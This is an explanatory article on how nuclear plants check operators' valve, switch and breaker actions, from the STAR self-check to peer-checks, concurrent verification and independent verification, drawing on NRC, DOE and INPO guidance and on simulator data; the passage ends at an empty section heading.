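# Self-checking, peer checks and independent verification in nuclear plant operations

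## Why nuclear plants check operators' actions

Operators at a nuclear power plant spend much of a shift opening and closing valves, turning switches, and connecting or disconnecting motors at electrical breakers. An operator who acts on the wrong valve, or forgets to return the right one to its original position, can disable a safety system without anyone noticing, so plants use a graded set of checks on these actions. The simplest is the self-check, in which the performer (the person who takes the action) deliberately pauses before and after acting. The other checks add a second person, the verifier. In a peer-check, a colleague watches and agrees before the performer acts. In concurrent verification, two people each confirm the equipment's state on the spot. In independent verification, the verifier comes later, alone, to confirm the state in which the performer left the equipment.

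The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, made checks by a second person a general requirement in 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The industry later taught the checks under standard names.

### Idle equipment and duplicate trains

Valves control the flow of fluid through pipes, breakers connect motors to their power supply, and switches may control whether a pump starts automatically when the plant needs it. A system's alignment is the set of positions these parts must be in for it to work. Operators regularly have to disturb the alignment for maintenance and for routine tests of safety equipment. For example, a mechanic cannot safely open a pump that is under pressure, so an operator first shuts the valves on either side, opens the breaker and hangs tags warning others not to touch them. After the work, someone has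 to remove the tags and return every valve and breaker to its required position.

Mispositioned equipment is a valve, switch or breaker left in a state other than the one required. It can stay that way for a long time because most safety systems are normally idle. An emergency feedwater pump, for example, sends water to the steam generators, the vessels that carry heat away from the reactor, only when the normal supply fails. A closed valve in that pump's discharge pipe does not affect the plant's power output during normal operation. In *Review of Mispositioned Equipment*, an internal NRC memorandum, Israel (1994) wrote that the problem matters for safety because the equipment is unavailable when operators need it to limit an accident.

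In February 1982, one of two emergency diesel generators at the Rancho Seco plant in California was out of action for 29 hours without the control room knowing. Later that month, one of two high-pressure injection pumps, which force water into the reactor's cooling system, was out of action for 66 hours, also without the control room knowing. NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-51* (1984) explains that operators had kept filling in the log entries for both machines without making sure the entries were accurate. The crew also failed to respond properly to a trouble alarm on the diesel.

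One remedy is to wire the equipment so that a signal appears in the control room whenever a safety system is out of service. NRC guidance calls for this, but Israel noted in *Review of Mispositioned Equipment Events* (1994), the technical report that accompanied the memorandum, that plants differed in how widely and thoroughly they had done it. Someone has to check the equipment in person if there is no signal.

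Designers also protect against equipment failure by installing two or more duplicate sets of equipment, called trains, that can each perform the same safety function. A week after the Three Mile Island accident, NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) required plants with reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, the maker of the damaged one, to keep two independent flow paths for emergency feedwater, each able to carry the full flow. If one path became unavailable, the plant had 72 hours to restore it before it had to switch to a form of cooling that did not depend on the steam generators. If both were unavailable, the plant had to stop the nuclear chain reaction within one hour.

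The benefit of a second train depends on the two failing for unrelated reasons. If each were independently out of action one time in a hundred, both would be out together one time in ten thousand. One person who makes the same error on both trains cancels most of that gain. A similar error occurred at Turkey Point in Florida in April 1983. An operator was told to verify that certain valves in newly installed steam lines were shut, and to hang two tags on them. Five days later the same operator realized that the tags were on the older steam lines, which supplied emergency feedwater pumps B and C, and that the valves there were closed. Because pump A was already out for maintenance, Unit 3 was running at full power with none of its three steam-driven emergency feedwater pumps available.

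### Slips and critical steps

The Turkey Point error looks like a slip, which is a right intention carried out wrongly: the operator had the correct instruction but applied it to the wrong pipes. If the operator had misunderstood which lines were the new ones, it would be a mistake, which is a wrong intention carried out as planned because the person misunderstands the situation or the rule. The NRC did not record which it was. The difference matters when designing a check because a verifier who shares the operator's misunderstanding will look at the wrong valves, find them shut as expected, and sign off. A verifier who knows which lines the instruction meant will catch either kind of error.

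Critical steps, which cause immediate harm or cannot be undone if done wrongly, need to be checked before the performer acts. For example, opening the breaker of the wrong running pump may trip the reactor, shutting it down automatically within seconds. If a valve on an idle system is wrongly closed, there is usually time to find and reverse the error, so a later check can still help if it happens before the plant needs the water. The NRC named unintended trips and safety equipment left inoperable as the two results of error that prompted its 1984 notice.

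### The closed valves at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island lost its normal feedwater. According to the chronology the NRC issued eight days later, all three emergency feedwater pumps were running at pressure within 30 seconds, but no water reached the steam generators because valves in the discharge lines of both trains were closed. The steam generators dried out over the next couple of minutes. About eight minutes into the accident, an operator found the valves closed and opened them, and within half a minute pressure in one steam generator began to recover.

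Operators had closed those valves two days earlier for a routine test of the pumps. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, could not establish why they were closed on the morning of the accident. The test crew may never have reopened them, or someone may have reopened them and someone else closed them again, possibly in the first minutes of the accident. The episode is therefore limited evidence about verification, because a second person checking the valves at the end of the test would have caught a failure to reopen them but not a later closure.

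The Commission concluded that eight minutes without emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the confusion in the control room. The chronology fits that finding, since the core began to heat up between an hour and three quarters and two hours into the accident, more than an hour and a half after feedwater had returned to the steam generators. A relief valve at the top of the reactor's cooling system had opened in the first seconds to let off pressure and then failed to close, and operators did not isolate it for more than two hours. Meanwhile, they cut back the high-pressure injection that was replacing the lost water, because the water level shown for the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure, suggested that the system was full when it was not. This is a clear example of a mistake. The operators did what they meant to do, so a verifier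 sent to check that the pump was off would have confirmed that it was.

Some later NRC papers give the valves a larger part in the accident. Israel wrote in his 1994 technical report that they "contributed to the initiation" of the accident, but they cannot have done so, because the emergency system was needed only after normal feedwater was lost. Ten years earlier, the NRC had called the valves perhaps the most notorious case of staff error making an event more severe. The Commission's finding supports this only to the extent that the valves distracted the crew. The NRC's first account, written within days of the accident, listed the two blocked trains first among six potential failures behind the core damage, but it described the information as preliminary.

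The closed valves still mattered, because both trains of a safety system were unavailable when needed and the crew took eight minutes to find out.

### The rule of a second person

The NRC's first orders after the accident covered equipment and procedures but did not require a second checker. NRC's *Bulletin 79-06* (1979), dated 11 April, gave plants with pressurized water reactors (those that keep the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling) 14 days to respond, except for the Babcock & Wilcox plants, which had already received their own bulletin. Plants had to review the positions of all safety-related valves and the procedures for returning each valve to its correct position after maintenance or testing. Staff had to verify that a safety system's duplicate worked before taking the system out of service, verify the system itself when they returned it, and explicitly tell the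 reactor operators both times. NRC's *Bulletin 79-08*, a parallel document for boiling water reactors, directed plants to study the consequences of blocking both trains of a safety system at once. The NRC had already required the Babcock & Wilcox plants to lock in position the hand-operated valves that could cut off emergency feedwater, or to control them in some equally positive way.

In November 1980, the NRC introduced checks by a second person in NUREG-0737, its plan of improvements after the Three Mile Island accident. Item I.C.6 required plants to revise their procedures, where necessary, to include an effective system for verifying that staff had carried out operating activities correctly. A second qualified person was to verify measures such as the tagging of equipment, except where doing so meant significant radiation exposure. When equipment important to safety returned to service,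 a second qualified operator was to verify its alignment. The plant could skip this check only if a functional test could prove, without compromising safety, that all the equipment, valves and switches involved were correctly aligned.

That exception is stricter than it may appear. A functional test has a great advantage over a human checker because its result does not depend on what anyone believes about the valves. But it checks only the equipment it exercises. The NRC warned in 1984 that running a pump on recirculation, where the water loops back to its source, may leave some of the system's valves untested. At Three Mile Island, the pumps reached pressure even though the valves downstream of them were closed. The test itself can also be inadequate. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, workers assembled a containment valve incorrectly, and periodic tests missed the fault for over 21 months.

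By June 1984 the NRC had concluded that errors of this kind were still happening too often. Its inspectors found plants that had not adequately defined "independent verification" and "qualified personnel", and procedures that did not make clear what a person had to complete before signing. In its notice, the agency said that two qualified people, working independently, should each verify that equipment is back in its proper state and sign for it. One of them may rely on control-room instruments if the indication is positive and the person observes it directly. They should verify safety equipment this way when its alignment changes while the plant requires the system, and again before the plant enters any operating mode that requires it. They should also verify the alignment of every safety system after a maintenance outage. As an information notice, the document carried little force of its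 own, and plants did not have to reply.

The notice also answered the plants' complaint that independent verification takes too much time and shows a lack of confidence in operators. The NRC called this view shortsighted. It wrote that verification simply recognizes that "even the best operators will make an occasional error", and that a second check is necessary where the consequences of an error are extreme. The reply works because it doesn't depend on a judgment about any particular operator. If a plant's staff reposition equipment ten thousand times in a year and get it right 99.9% of the time, they will still make ten errors, even if nobody is careless.

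The agency went further, saying that adequate verification could have prevented many of the events behind its serious enforcement actions since 1979. Its examples only partly support this. Turkey Point does, since a second person sent to the new steam lines would have found no tags there. Arkansas Nuclear One is a much weaker example, because three quarterly tests in a row showed a station battery outside its limits and nobody corrected it. The company blamed procedures that listed the limits without saying that a value outside them meant a failed test. A second tester using the same procedures could easily have signed off on the same results. The argument that competent people occasionally make mistakes supports checking for slips, but it applies much less where the instructions are at fault.

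### From rule to tool

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 in response to the Three Mile Island accident, approached checking from the worker's side. It included the checks in a wider body of training that the industry calls human performance, and treated each as a named tool that workers can practise and supervisors can watch for on the job. INPO explained this approach in a 2002 course reference and revised it in a 2006 manual.

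INPO restricts many of its documents to members. The fullest public version of this material came from the US Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the government's nuclear laboratories and weapons sites. DOE acknowledged in the preface to its *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) that it had patterned its courses on INPO's model and drawn heavily on the two INPO texts. The handbook's first volume covers concepts, and a companion volume describes the tools for individuals, work teams and managers.

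In its 1984 notice, the NRC had referred to the occasional error that even the best operators make, but DOE held in the handbook that human error is not random and is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system, connected to people's tools, tasks and working environment. On that view, a check catches the error, but the plant still has to find out why it was likely.

The tool that operators use most on their own is STAR (Stop, Think, Act, Review), the standard form of the self-check. It is unclear who devised STAR or when. DOE credited INPO with the research and practice behind the handbook as a whole, so the immediate source of the department's version is the nuclear industry.

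## Self-checking with Stop, Think, Act, Review

Suppose a supervisor tells an operator to shut valve A, one of two identical-looking valves that sit side by side. Each valve supplies steam to the turbine that drives one emergency feedwater pump. Mechanics are about to work on pump A, so pump B has to stay ready. If the operator shuts valve B by accident, pump B cannot run, and once the mechanics open up pump A, neither pump is available.

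An operator performs STAR alone, in the minute or so around an action such as turning a handwheel. It needs nobody else, so a plant can ask for it on every action. It does not replace a check by a second person. In a 1994 review, the NRC said that STAR does not satisfy its expectation of independent verification.

### The four steps

DOE describes the steps in the second volume of its handbook, which the department still listed in April 2026. In the first step, Stop, the operator pauses and deals with any distractions, such as a colleague talking or a busy radio, before touching anything.

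In the thinking step, the operator states the expected result, which here is that valve A will move from open to shut and the reading on the pressure gauge for pump A's steam line will fall. The operator also compares the conditions at the valve with the procedure, checking that valve A is open now, as the procedure assumes. Finally, the operator plans for a surprise. If the gauge reading doesn't change, for example, the operator will turn the valve back and call the control room. The *Materials and Fuels Complex Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture Pocket Guide* (Crone, 2021), a booklet for staff at a group of nuclear research facilities in Idaho, turns this step into questions for workers to ask themselves, including what could go wrong, whether they are ready for it, and what they will check afterwards.

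In the acting step, the operator follows a fixed order: touch and read the label, compare it with the written instruction, and then turn the handwheel without having looked away. Crone's version also has the worker say the component's name aloud and keep a hand on it until the action is finished. Without these precautions, an operator who reads label A, looks down at the procedure and reaches out again could easily take hold of valve B.

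In the review, the operator compares the result with what was expected. If the gauge reading on pump A's line falls, the job is done. If it does not change, the operator carries out the plan made a minute earlier.

Crone tells workers to use STAR before they manipulate any equipment. The guide also lists times when STAR is especially needed, such as after an interruption, under time pressure, or when a worker is doing a task for the first time.

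### Attention and prediction

STAR brings the operator's attention back to the action being performed. People carry out familiar actions with little conscious thought, and an operator doing so can reach for the wrong one of two identical valves. DOE calls self-checking particularly effective for such skill-based, repetitive tasks.

The Idaho guide sorts work into three modes and gives an error rate for each. In skill-based work, the main cause of error is inattention, and people err about once in 10,000 actions. In rule-based work, where a person chooses a response from memorized or written rules, the main cause is misinterpretation, and the rate is about 1 in 1,000. In knowledge-based work, no rule fits, so the person has to reason from an understanding of the system. That understanding is often inaccurate, and the error rate is about 1 in 2.

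Crone recommends self-checking as the remedy for errors made in the skill-based mode. According to the guide, this mode accounts for 25% of all errors, the rule-based mode for 60% and the knowledge-based mode for 15%. If self-checking prevented every skill-based error but no others, 75% of errors would remain.

These figures are rough, and the guide includes no data to support them. The order of the three modes is more credible than the numbers. Dividing each mode's share of errors by its error rate gives the relative amount of work people do in that mode, and by this calculation about one action in 10,000 is knowledge-based. That is hard to believe of a research site where, according to Crone, many experiments involve some knowledge-based work.

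STAR also requires the operator to predict the result of an action. Solberg and Kwei-Narh (2023), in *Human Performance Improvement Tools and Situation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Outage Work*, divide a worker's grasp of a situation into perceiving what is there, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. They place self-checking at the third stage because the worker has to think through the effect of an action before taking it. Their argument is conceptual, and they write that it still needs testing, but it does explain why the operator has to state the expected result before acting. An operator who has already said that the gauge on line A will fall has to respond if it doesn't, while one who only glances at the gauge afterwards can more easily find a reason why the reading is fine.

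The label comparison can catch an error before the valve moves, while the prediction mostly helps afterwards. That is soon enough for the steam valve, which the operator can reopen within seconds, but too late for a critical step. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) describes a student who was starting up a simulated reactor and needed the button that blocks one of the automatic shutdown signals, but pressed the reactor trip button instead. Even a careful review could only have confirmed that the reactor had tripped.

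### Slips, mistakes and omissions

An operator who means to shut valve A but reaches for valve B has made a slip, which STAR gives two chances to catch. Before shutting the valve, the operator can notice that its label reads B while the instruction says A. If the operator misses that, the gauge reading on pump A's line will stay up after valve B is shut. Both checks are possible because the operator intends the right action and so has a correct standard to check against.

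Now suppose the operator misheard the supervisor and wrongly believes the job is to shut valve B. The operator stops, predicts that the gauge on pump B's line will fall, touches label B, shuts the valve and watches the gauge fall. The operator has followed every step correctly but has taken the wrong pump out of service.

The operator can still catch this mistake by comparing the label with the written instruction, which lists A whatever the operator remembers. It is therefore important to carry the document to the valve. But if the planner who wrote the instruction confused the two pumps and wrote B, the document, the label, the prediction and the gauge will all agree. The check then cannot expose the error unless the operator happens to know which pump the mechanics are about to open.

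The review can catch a mistake when the operator can see that the plant's response differs from what they expected. For example, an operator who shuts valve B believing that pump B is already out of service will be surprised if an alarm then shows that the pump has just become unavailable. An idle system may have no such alarm, so the review may miss the same mistake there.

STAR helps even less when an operator forgets to shut the valve at all, because the check starts only when someone is about to act. In simulators, operators omit simple actions more often than they do them wrongly. *Estimating Recovery Failure Probabilities in Off-normal Situations from Full-Scope Simulator Data* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2016) analyzed training sessions of Korean control-room crews. The sessions contained 712 occasions for operating a simple control, such as one that opens or closes a valve. Operators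 omitted the action 11 times and did it wrongly twice. Park and colleagues report that crews in newer, fully digital control rooms omitted 34 of 2,762 such actions and did 3 wrongly. Together, the two sets of data contain 45 omissions and 5 wrong actions.

Operators seldom touch the wrong control, which may mean that self-checking is aimed at the rarer kind of error, or that the error is rare because operators check themselves. The counts cannot show which is true. The counts also come from control rooms, and an operator out in the plant, facing two bare valves with a label on each, may well pick the wrong one more often.

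### Pausing when unsure

STAR has a companion rule that DOE calls "pause when unsure." A worker who is confused or in doubt stops, leaves the equipment alone and gets help. DOE's reason is that people in unfamiliar situations have an error rate between 10 and 50 percent. The Idaho guide's figure for knowledge-based work, about 1 in 2, is at the top of that range.

If pausing lets a worker find the right procedure or someone who knows the system, the work becomes rule-based and, by the guide's figures, the chance of error falls to about 1 in 1,000, a reduction of between a hundredfold and five-hundredfold. The underlying rates are so uncertain that the exact multiple means little, but a few minutes' delay seems worthwhile in most situations except emergencies, when waiting can affect the outcome.

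Crone gives the rule its own procedure. The worker suspends the activity, warns anyone who may be at risk, reviews the situation and makes changes before resuming, notifying the shift supervisor if required. If that doesn't resolve the problem, the worker issues a formal stop-work order.

The rule's weakness is that it depends on the worker feeling doubt. The operator who misheard the instruction feels no doubt about valve B and so has no reason to pause. Solberg and Kwei-Narh similarly write that a worker needs a good enough mental model of the task to recognize when something is outside the plan. People with little understanding of the task therefore need the rule most but may be the least able to apply it. This matters during maintenance outages, when plants bring in many contractors and less experienced staff.

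Tying the pause to things a worker can observe partly solves this problem. Crone's guide tells workers to stop when they feel unsure, but also when conditions change, when results differ from expectations, or when the work no longer matches the procedure. An operator who is confident but wrong can still notice that the gauge did not fall. But if the operator shuts valve B and the gauge on line B falls as predicted, nothing prompts a pause. Solberg and Kwei-Narh propose a task preview and a briefing before the job, so that the worker starts with a better understanding. In the example, a briefing that names pump A as the one under repair would give the operator a second fact to compare with the instruction.

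### How a self-check decays

A worker can appear to follow STAR while getting little of its benefit. DOE warns against performing several actions in rapid succession, which leaves no time to predict or review each one. An operator who shuts six valves in half a minute will at best glance at the sixth. DOE also warns against failing to check again after losing sight of the component or letting go of it. An operator who identifies valve A and then turns away to fetch a wrench has to start over, because the earlier check only showed where the operator's hand was at the time.

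Crone adds some other habits to avoid:

- talking to someone, or being on the telephone, during the action
- checking without the work document, so that the label is compared only with memory
- attempting more than one action at a time
- carrying on when a question or discrepancy comes up

The last of these is probably the worst, since the check has worked by then and the worker overrides it.

Repetition may do more damage than any of these habits. Oedewald, Skjerve and colleagues report in *Human performance tools in nuclear power plant maintenance activities* that work risks becoming mechanistic when plants press such tools on their staff. STAR seems especially exposed to this risk because it is meant to interrupt automatic behavior, and someone who touches and reads labels forty times a shift can learn to do that automatically too. A supervisor can see an operator pause and touch the label,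 but not whether the operator predicted the result of the action.

### How often people catch their own errors

No published trial seems to have compared operators who use STAR with operators who do not. The NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory for a similar comparison, of performance with and without self-checking. The project had only one year, so Park and colleagues reanalyzed existing simulator data instead of running new sessions. They counted it as self-checking whenever people corrected their own errors during a scenario, whether or not those people had used STAR. Their result therefore measures how often people notice their own errors, which corresponds roughly to the review step.

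The most direct figures come from an experiment with 36 licensed operators from Korean plants and 36 nuclear engineering students. Each participant ran a simulator alone, so nobody else could catch their errors. The experimenters used a simplified simulator and a more complex one modeled on a real type of pressurized water reactor. The table shows how many of their errors the participants corrected.

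| Kind of task | Operators, simplified simulator | Operators, complex simulator | Students, simplified simulator | Students, complex simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | no errors | 1 of 12 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 25 |
| Interpreting the situation | no errors | no errors | no errors | 0 of 10 |
| Choosing and following procedure steps | 5 of 18 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 30 |
| Carrying out actions | 7 of 34 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 47 | 0 of 17 |
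| Total | 12 of 52 | 3 of 27 | 6 of 68 | 0 of 82 |

The licensed operators corrected 15 of their 79 errors (19%), and the students corrected 6 of their 150 (4%). The report's list of corrected errors includes some kinds that its error counts put at zero, and adding these missing errors to the totals would slightly lower the percentages. The gap between the two groups is a reason for caution about experiments that test only students. For example, *An empirical study on the human error recovery failure probability when using soft controls* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2014) tested 48 nuclear engineering students in a mock-up of a digital control room.

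Some participants noticed the error almost at once. One operator closed a valve by mistake and reopened it nine seconds later. Others carried on until something in the procedure or on the display alerted them. Three operators skipped the step that starts the feedwater pumps and realized it between 37 and 300 seconds later, two of them when they checked the water levels in the steam generators. All three corrections on the complex simulator were of this slower kind. In one, which resembles the case of the look-alike valves, the operator had checked the low-power feedwater control valves instead of the main ones, and corrected the error when a later step required operating the main valves.

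Full crews show much the same pattern. Kim and colleagues found 140 errors in 223 training sessions that simulated emergencies and other abnormal situations. The person who made the error started the correction in only 15 cases, or 11%, and someone else started it in another 32. A prompt from the procedure led to 23 of those 47 corrections. The share for individuals is low partly because people can't find their own error once a colleague has pointed it out. However, the Korean participants who worked alone had no colleagues to find their errors first, and they did little better.

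The crew data only weakly support the idea that people catch their own slips more readily than their mistakes. Operators corrected 2 of their 8 errors in diagnosing the fault, which are clearly mistakes. They corrected none of their 11 omitted control actions, though colleagues caught 8 of them. These numbers are very small, and operators have many chances to revise a diagnosis because the crew keeps returning to it as new readings come in. Omissions also aren't a fair test of STAR, for the reason given above. The argument from the two valves therefore rests on its logic and has not yet been properly tested.

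All these figures also leave out the errors that self-checking prevents. If an operator reads label B, notices the mismatch and moves to valve A, an observer would record no error. The simulator data include only errors that got past any earlier checking, so STAR could still be very useful before the act even if people rarely correct errors afterwards. The low correction rate does suggest that people who skip the first three steps should not count on noticing the error later.

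Some analysts who estimate accident risk use the Cause-Based Decision Tree, an established method that multiplies the probability of an error by 0.1 when it credits the person's own review. This assumes that people catch nine in ten of their own errors, but the licensed operators who worked alone caught fewer than two in ten. Park and colleagues concluded that multiplying by such a recovery factor is reasonable but that the values may need adjustment.

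## Peer-checking, concurrent verification and independent verification

A second person can catch errors that the performer misses. DOE's handbook separates checking, which confirms an action to prevent an error, from verification, which confirms the condition of equipment. For example, a colleague might check that the operator is at valve A before the operator turns the handwheel, or go to valve A an hour later to verify that it is shut.

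Official definitions often mix the words "check" and "verify". In DOE's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), independent verification means that a separate qualified person checks whether an operation, or the position of a component, meets set criteria. DOE has since archived the guide, but it explains the reasoning more fully than the current rules do. DOE's *Conduct of Operations* (2026), the order that now covers the department's more hazardous nuclear facilities, keeps almost the same definition. The handbook's distinction is still useful because it settles where the second person should look, which is at what the performer is about to do when checking and at the equipment when verifying.

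Concurrent verification combines the checking done in a peer-check with the verification done in independent verification. Two people agree on the action beforehand and confirm the equipment's state afterwards.

| | Peer-check | Concurrent verification | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is there | The performer and a knowledgeable colleague | The performer and a qualified verifier | The verifier alone, after the performer has left |
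| When the second person looks | Before and during the action | Before, during and after the action | After the action |
| What the second person looks at | The chosen component and the intended action | The procedure step, the component, the action and the resulting state | The component's label and its state as found, compared with the document |
| Whether they talk | Yes, the performer states the action and the colleague agrees or objects | Yes, once each has read the step separately | No |
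| What they sign | Usually nothing | Both sign for the step | Each signs for their own part |

Commercial plants write their own versions. Ameren's *Callaway Energy Center Nuclear Professional & Standards Handbook*, a quick reference for staff at the Missouri plant, contains steps for all three methods, and some of the steps differ from DOE's.

### Agreeing before the action

The job is again to shut valve A, which supplies steam to emergency feedwater pump A, and to leave its twin, valve B, open. For a peer-check, the operator brings a colleague who knows the system, and both self-check. The operator reads the step, touches label A and says aloud that the valve is about to go from open to shut. The colleague compares the label and the stated action with the instruction, then agrees or tells the operator to stop. The operator turns the handwheel only after the colleague agrees.

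The colleague keeps watching after the two have agreed. At Callaway, the performer must act in a way that lets the peer-checker stop a wrong action. If the operator looks down at the procedure and then takes hold of valve B instead, the colleague can still step in. After the action, both check for the expected fall in pressure in pump A's steam line.

INPO's classroom exercise *Peer-Checking* (2004) uses two light switches to reproduce the problem. The trainer labels them 1B23C2 and 1B33C2, which differ by one character, and asks two experienced volunteers to turn off the first. The volunteers may start in the hallway and walk in together, because a peer-check does not require separation. The trainer then asks the class how a peer-check differs from concurrent verification and in which jobs a peer-check would not work.

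A peer-check works well against slips, because the colleague sees the wrong hand movement before it has any effect, but it is less reliable against mistakes. In Ameren's sequence, the performer states the intended action before the colleague confirms the component. An operator who misheard the supervisor will name the wrong valve, and a colleague who checks the label only against those words will agree. The colleague therefore needs the written instruction too.

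Workers at Callaway can use a peer-check in any situation, including critical steps, identifying parts and office work. They don't need to plan it in advance, and Ameren's steps for it do not include a signature. The check therefore takes little effort, but nobody can tell from the paperwork whether the colleague read the label or agreed without reading it.

### Reading the step separately

In concurrent verification, the operator and the verifier each read the procedure step and work out what it requires. They identify valve A and agree on the action, and then the verifier watches the operator shut the valve. Both confirm the result and sign. This gives them a better chance of catching the misheard instruction, because a verifier who has just read the step expects valve A and will object when the operator names valve B.

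The value of the separate reading depends partly on what the two people do next. In its 1993 guide, DOE told the operator and the verifier to identify the component independently before agreeing on the action. At Callaway, both people read the step, but the performer locates the component and the verifier concurs. This difference could matter if an operator who needs valve A goes to an identical valve B. If the verifier has to find valve A unaided, the two may end up at different valves, which exposes the error. If the operator leads the verifier to valve B, the verifier can still catch the error by reading the label, but has to overcome the impression of already being in the right place.

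DOE concedes in the handbook that two people working side by side cannot achieve true independence. The verifier sees which valve the operator is looking at and hears how sure the operator sounds. Under the looser definition in the 2026 order, the verifier in concurrent dual verification (DOE's name for this method) "independently observes and/or confirms" the operation. Given the handbook's concession, "independently" can only mean that verifiers form their own view, even if the operator influences it.

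### Returning to the valve later

In independent verification, the operator shuts valve A, signs for it and leaves. The verifier comes later, out of the operator's sight and hearing. The verifier must use the document to identify the valve and its required position, then check its actual position without changing it.

DOE does not accept the relative height of a valve's stem, the rod attached to the handwheel, as a reliable sign of the valve's position. Even a mechanical position indicator can be wrong after maintenance or normal use. The preferred way to check a hand-operated valve is to try to turn it in the closing direction. A shut valve will not move, but an open one will move slightly, and the verifier then puts it back where it was. The verifier must never test a shut valve by opening it, because even a slight opening can put pressure on the pipe beyond it or release hazardous material.

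Because mechanics are about to open the pump, the operator hangs a danger tag on valve A, and after that nobody may turn the handwheel, even to check the valve's position. The verifier instead confirms that the tag is on the right valve and that the position written on the tag matches the procedure, then looks for other evidence, such as the pressure in the steam line.

The verifier should also look at valve B. DOE's guide gives nearly the same example, in which one of two duplicate pumps that discharge into a common pipe has to come out of service. DOE asks for independent verification that the remaining pump is correctly aligned and that nobody has isolated it by accident. Valve B should have no tag, so the verifier can test the handwheel. If the operator shut and tagged the wrong valve, the verifier will find valve A open and untagged, and a tag on valve B.

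The verifier stops and tells the supervisor instead of correcting the error. DOE's reason is that anyone can make a mistake, and the verifier may be the one who is wrong. The supervisor may check the valve in person and must approve any change. The verifier waits for this approval even while pump B is out of action, because if the verifier opened valve B without asking, nobody would have checked that action.

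At Callaway, written instructions can let the verifier wait until the performer has finished a section or series of steps. This saves trips, but an error in the first step then lasts until the end of the series.

### Freedom of thought

Plants separate the performer and the verifier in time and distance so that the verifier's judgement does not depend on what the performer said, did or believed. DOE calls this freedom of thought. Ameren's definition includes separation in thought as well as in time and distance.

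In its 1993 guide, DOE argues for separating the verifier from the operator. A verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, check the label, operate the component and mark off the step is naturally inclined to assume that everything was done correctly. But the operator could have misread the procedure or the label, identified the wrong equipment, or performed the wrong operation. A verifier who was elsewhere at the time hasn't formed that impression and has to check the procedure and the labels personally.

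This is plausible, but it is an argument about how people tend to think. DOE wrote that industry experience shows double-checking reduces unintended events. It gave no figures and did not compare verifiers who worked apart from the performer with those who stood beside them.

Time and distance also do not guarantee freedom of thought. The operator might mention over lunch that valve A was stiff but is now shut. A checklist that already has the operator's initials in the first column gives the verifier much the same information. DOE advised that instructions should minimize interaction between the performer and the verifier, but the two may still share a checklist.

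DOE has the verifier identify each tagged component from the same procedures, drawings, checklists and labels that the performer used. If the planner wrote B instead of A, both people will go to the wrong valve, however far apart they work. Thinking independently protects the verifier from the performer's errors, but not from errors in the sources they both use.

DOE went a little further for one important calculation, the estimate staff make before startup of the control rod position at which the chain reaction will sustain itself. In at least two incidents, nobody noticed an error in this estimate until startup was under way, and operators had to shut the reactors down again. DOE then told all its reactor facilities to have the calculation done twice, independently, and to have a manager reconcile any differences before startup. If staff use a computer program, they have to determine its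 inputs twice, independently. This catches a wrong input, but a fault in the program would affect both results.

### Preventing an error or finding it afterwards

DOE holds that independent verification is more likely to catch an error than a check made side by side, because the performer has not influenced the verifier. But the verifier arrives after the action. If the operator shuts valve B by mistake, pump B stays unavailable until someone finds the error. That may do no harm if the plant doesn't need pump B in the meantime and the verifier arrives before the mechanics start work on pump A. At a critical step, only a check before or during the action can prevent the harm.

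DOE therefore prescribes concurrent verification for some jumpers. A jumper is a temporary wire that connects two points in a circuit, for instance to bypass a switch during a test. Connecting it to the wrong terminal can immediately shut down critical equipment or set off a safety system. So the technician and the verifier each identify the terminals and agree on the connection, and then the verifier watches the technician make it.

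Throttle valves need concurrent verification for a different reason. These valves have to stand partly open, and an operator often sets one by closing it fully and then opening it a specified number of turns. A verifier who repeated the count later would replace the operator's setting with a new, unverified one. DOE prefers to mark the stem so that a verifier can see the position without touching the valve. If that is not possible, the verifier should be present when the operator sets the valve. The verifier then confirms that it is the right valve, that the operator has read the required position correctly and that the count is right.

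The exam study notes *Independent/Concurrent Verification* summarize one plant's rule for throttle valves. The second operator goes with the first and may watch the valve being set. The second operator then separately counts the turns, checks a process reading such as flow, or reads the valve's scale if it has one. The notes call this both independent and concurrent verification in the same sentence. Under the definitions above, it is concurrent because the second operator accompanied the first. Calling it independent could lead someone who later reads the signatures to assume that the two operators visited the valve separately.

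A verifier sometimes has to watch the work being done because the finished job does not show how the performer did it. For example, workers may have to tighten the bolts on a cover in a particular order and to a specified torque to avoid damaging it. Someone who inspects the cover later cannot tell which bolt they tightened first.

The trade-off also explains why different rules seem to rank the methods differently. Under the 2026 order, facilities must define which equipment and situations require independent verification and which situations, "if any", allow concurrent verification. DOE's *Conduct of Operations* (2025), a parallel order for facilities under the department's Office of Nuclear Energy, contains the same provision. In both orders, concurrent verification is an exception that gives up some independence. At Callaway, written instructions require it as extra protection when a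 wrong action would cause immediate and irreversible harm. Both positions make sense because the two methods have complementary strengths.

A plant can use both methods on the same step if it can spare a third person. Ameren does not allow anyone who peer-checked or concurrently verified an action to also verify it independently.

### Choosing what to verify

DOE asks for independent verification of only some operations. A facility selects equipment whose failure would affect nuclear safety, the health of workers or the public, the environment, or the facility's main purpose, then decides when to verify it. This is usually when equipment is taken out of service and when it is put back, because mechanics may have moved valves inside the tagged area or testers may have left switches in the test position.

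DOE allows exceptions with the operations supervisor's approval. A drain valve on a heat exchanger may not need verifying if the cooling system would work with the valve in either position. The same is true of a component if a reliable indicator or alarm would immediately show an operator that it was in the wrong position. Ordinary valve position lights do not meet that standard.

The remaining exception is for verification that would expose someone to significant radiation or hazardous material. In *Computerizing Verification Tasks* (Ito, 2015), David Ziebell of the power industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) explains that a worker who enters the containment building to align valves absorbs a dose of radiation, and so does a second person who enters to verify them. DOE's answer is to find another method, such as reading instruments from a safe place. At Callaway, the shift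 manager or control room supervisor may waive independent verification in such cases.

### Relying on the other person

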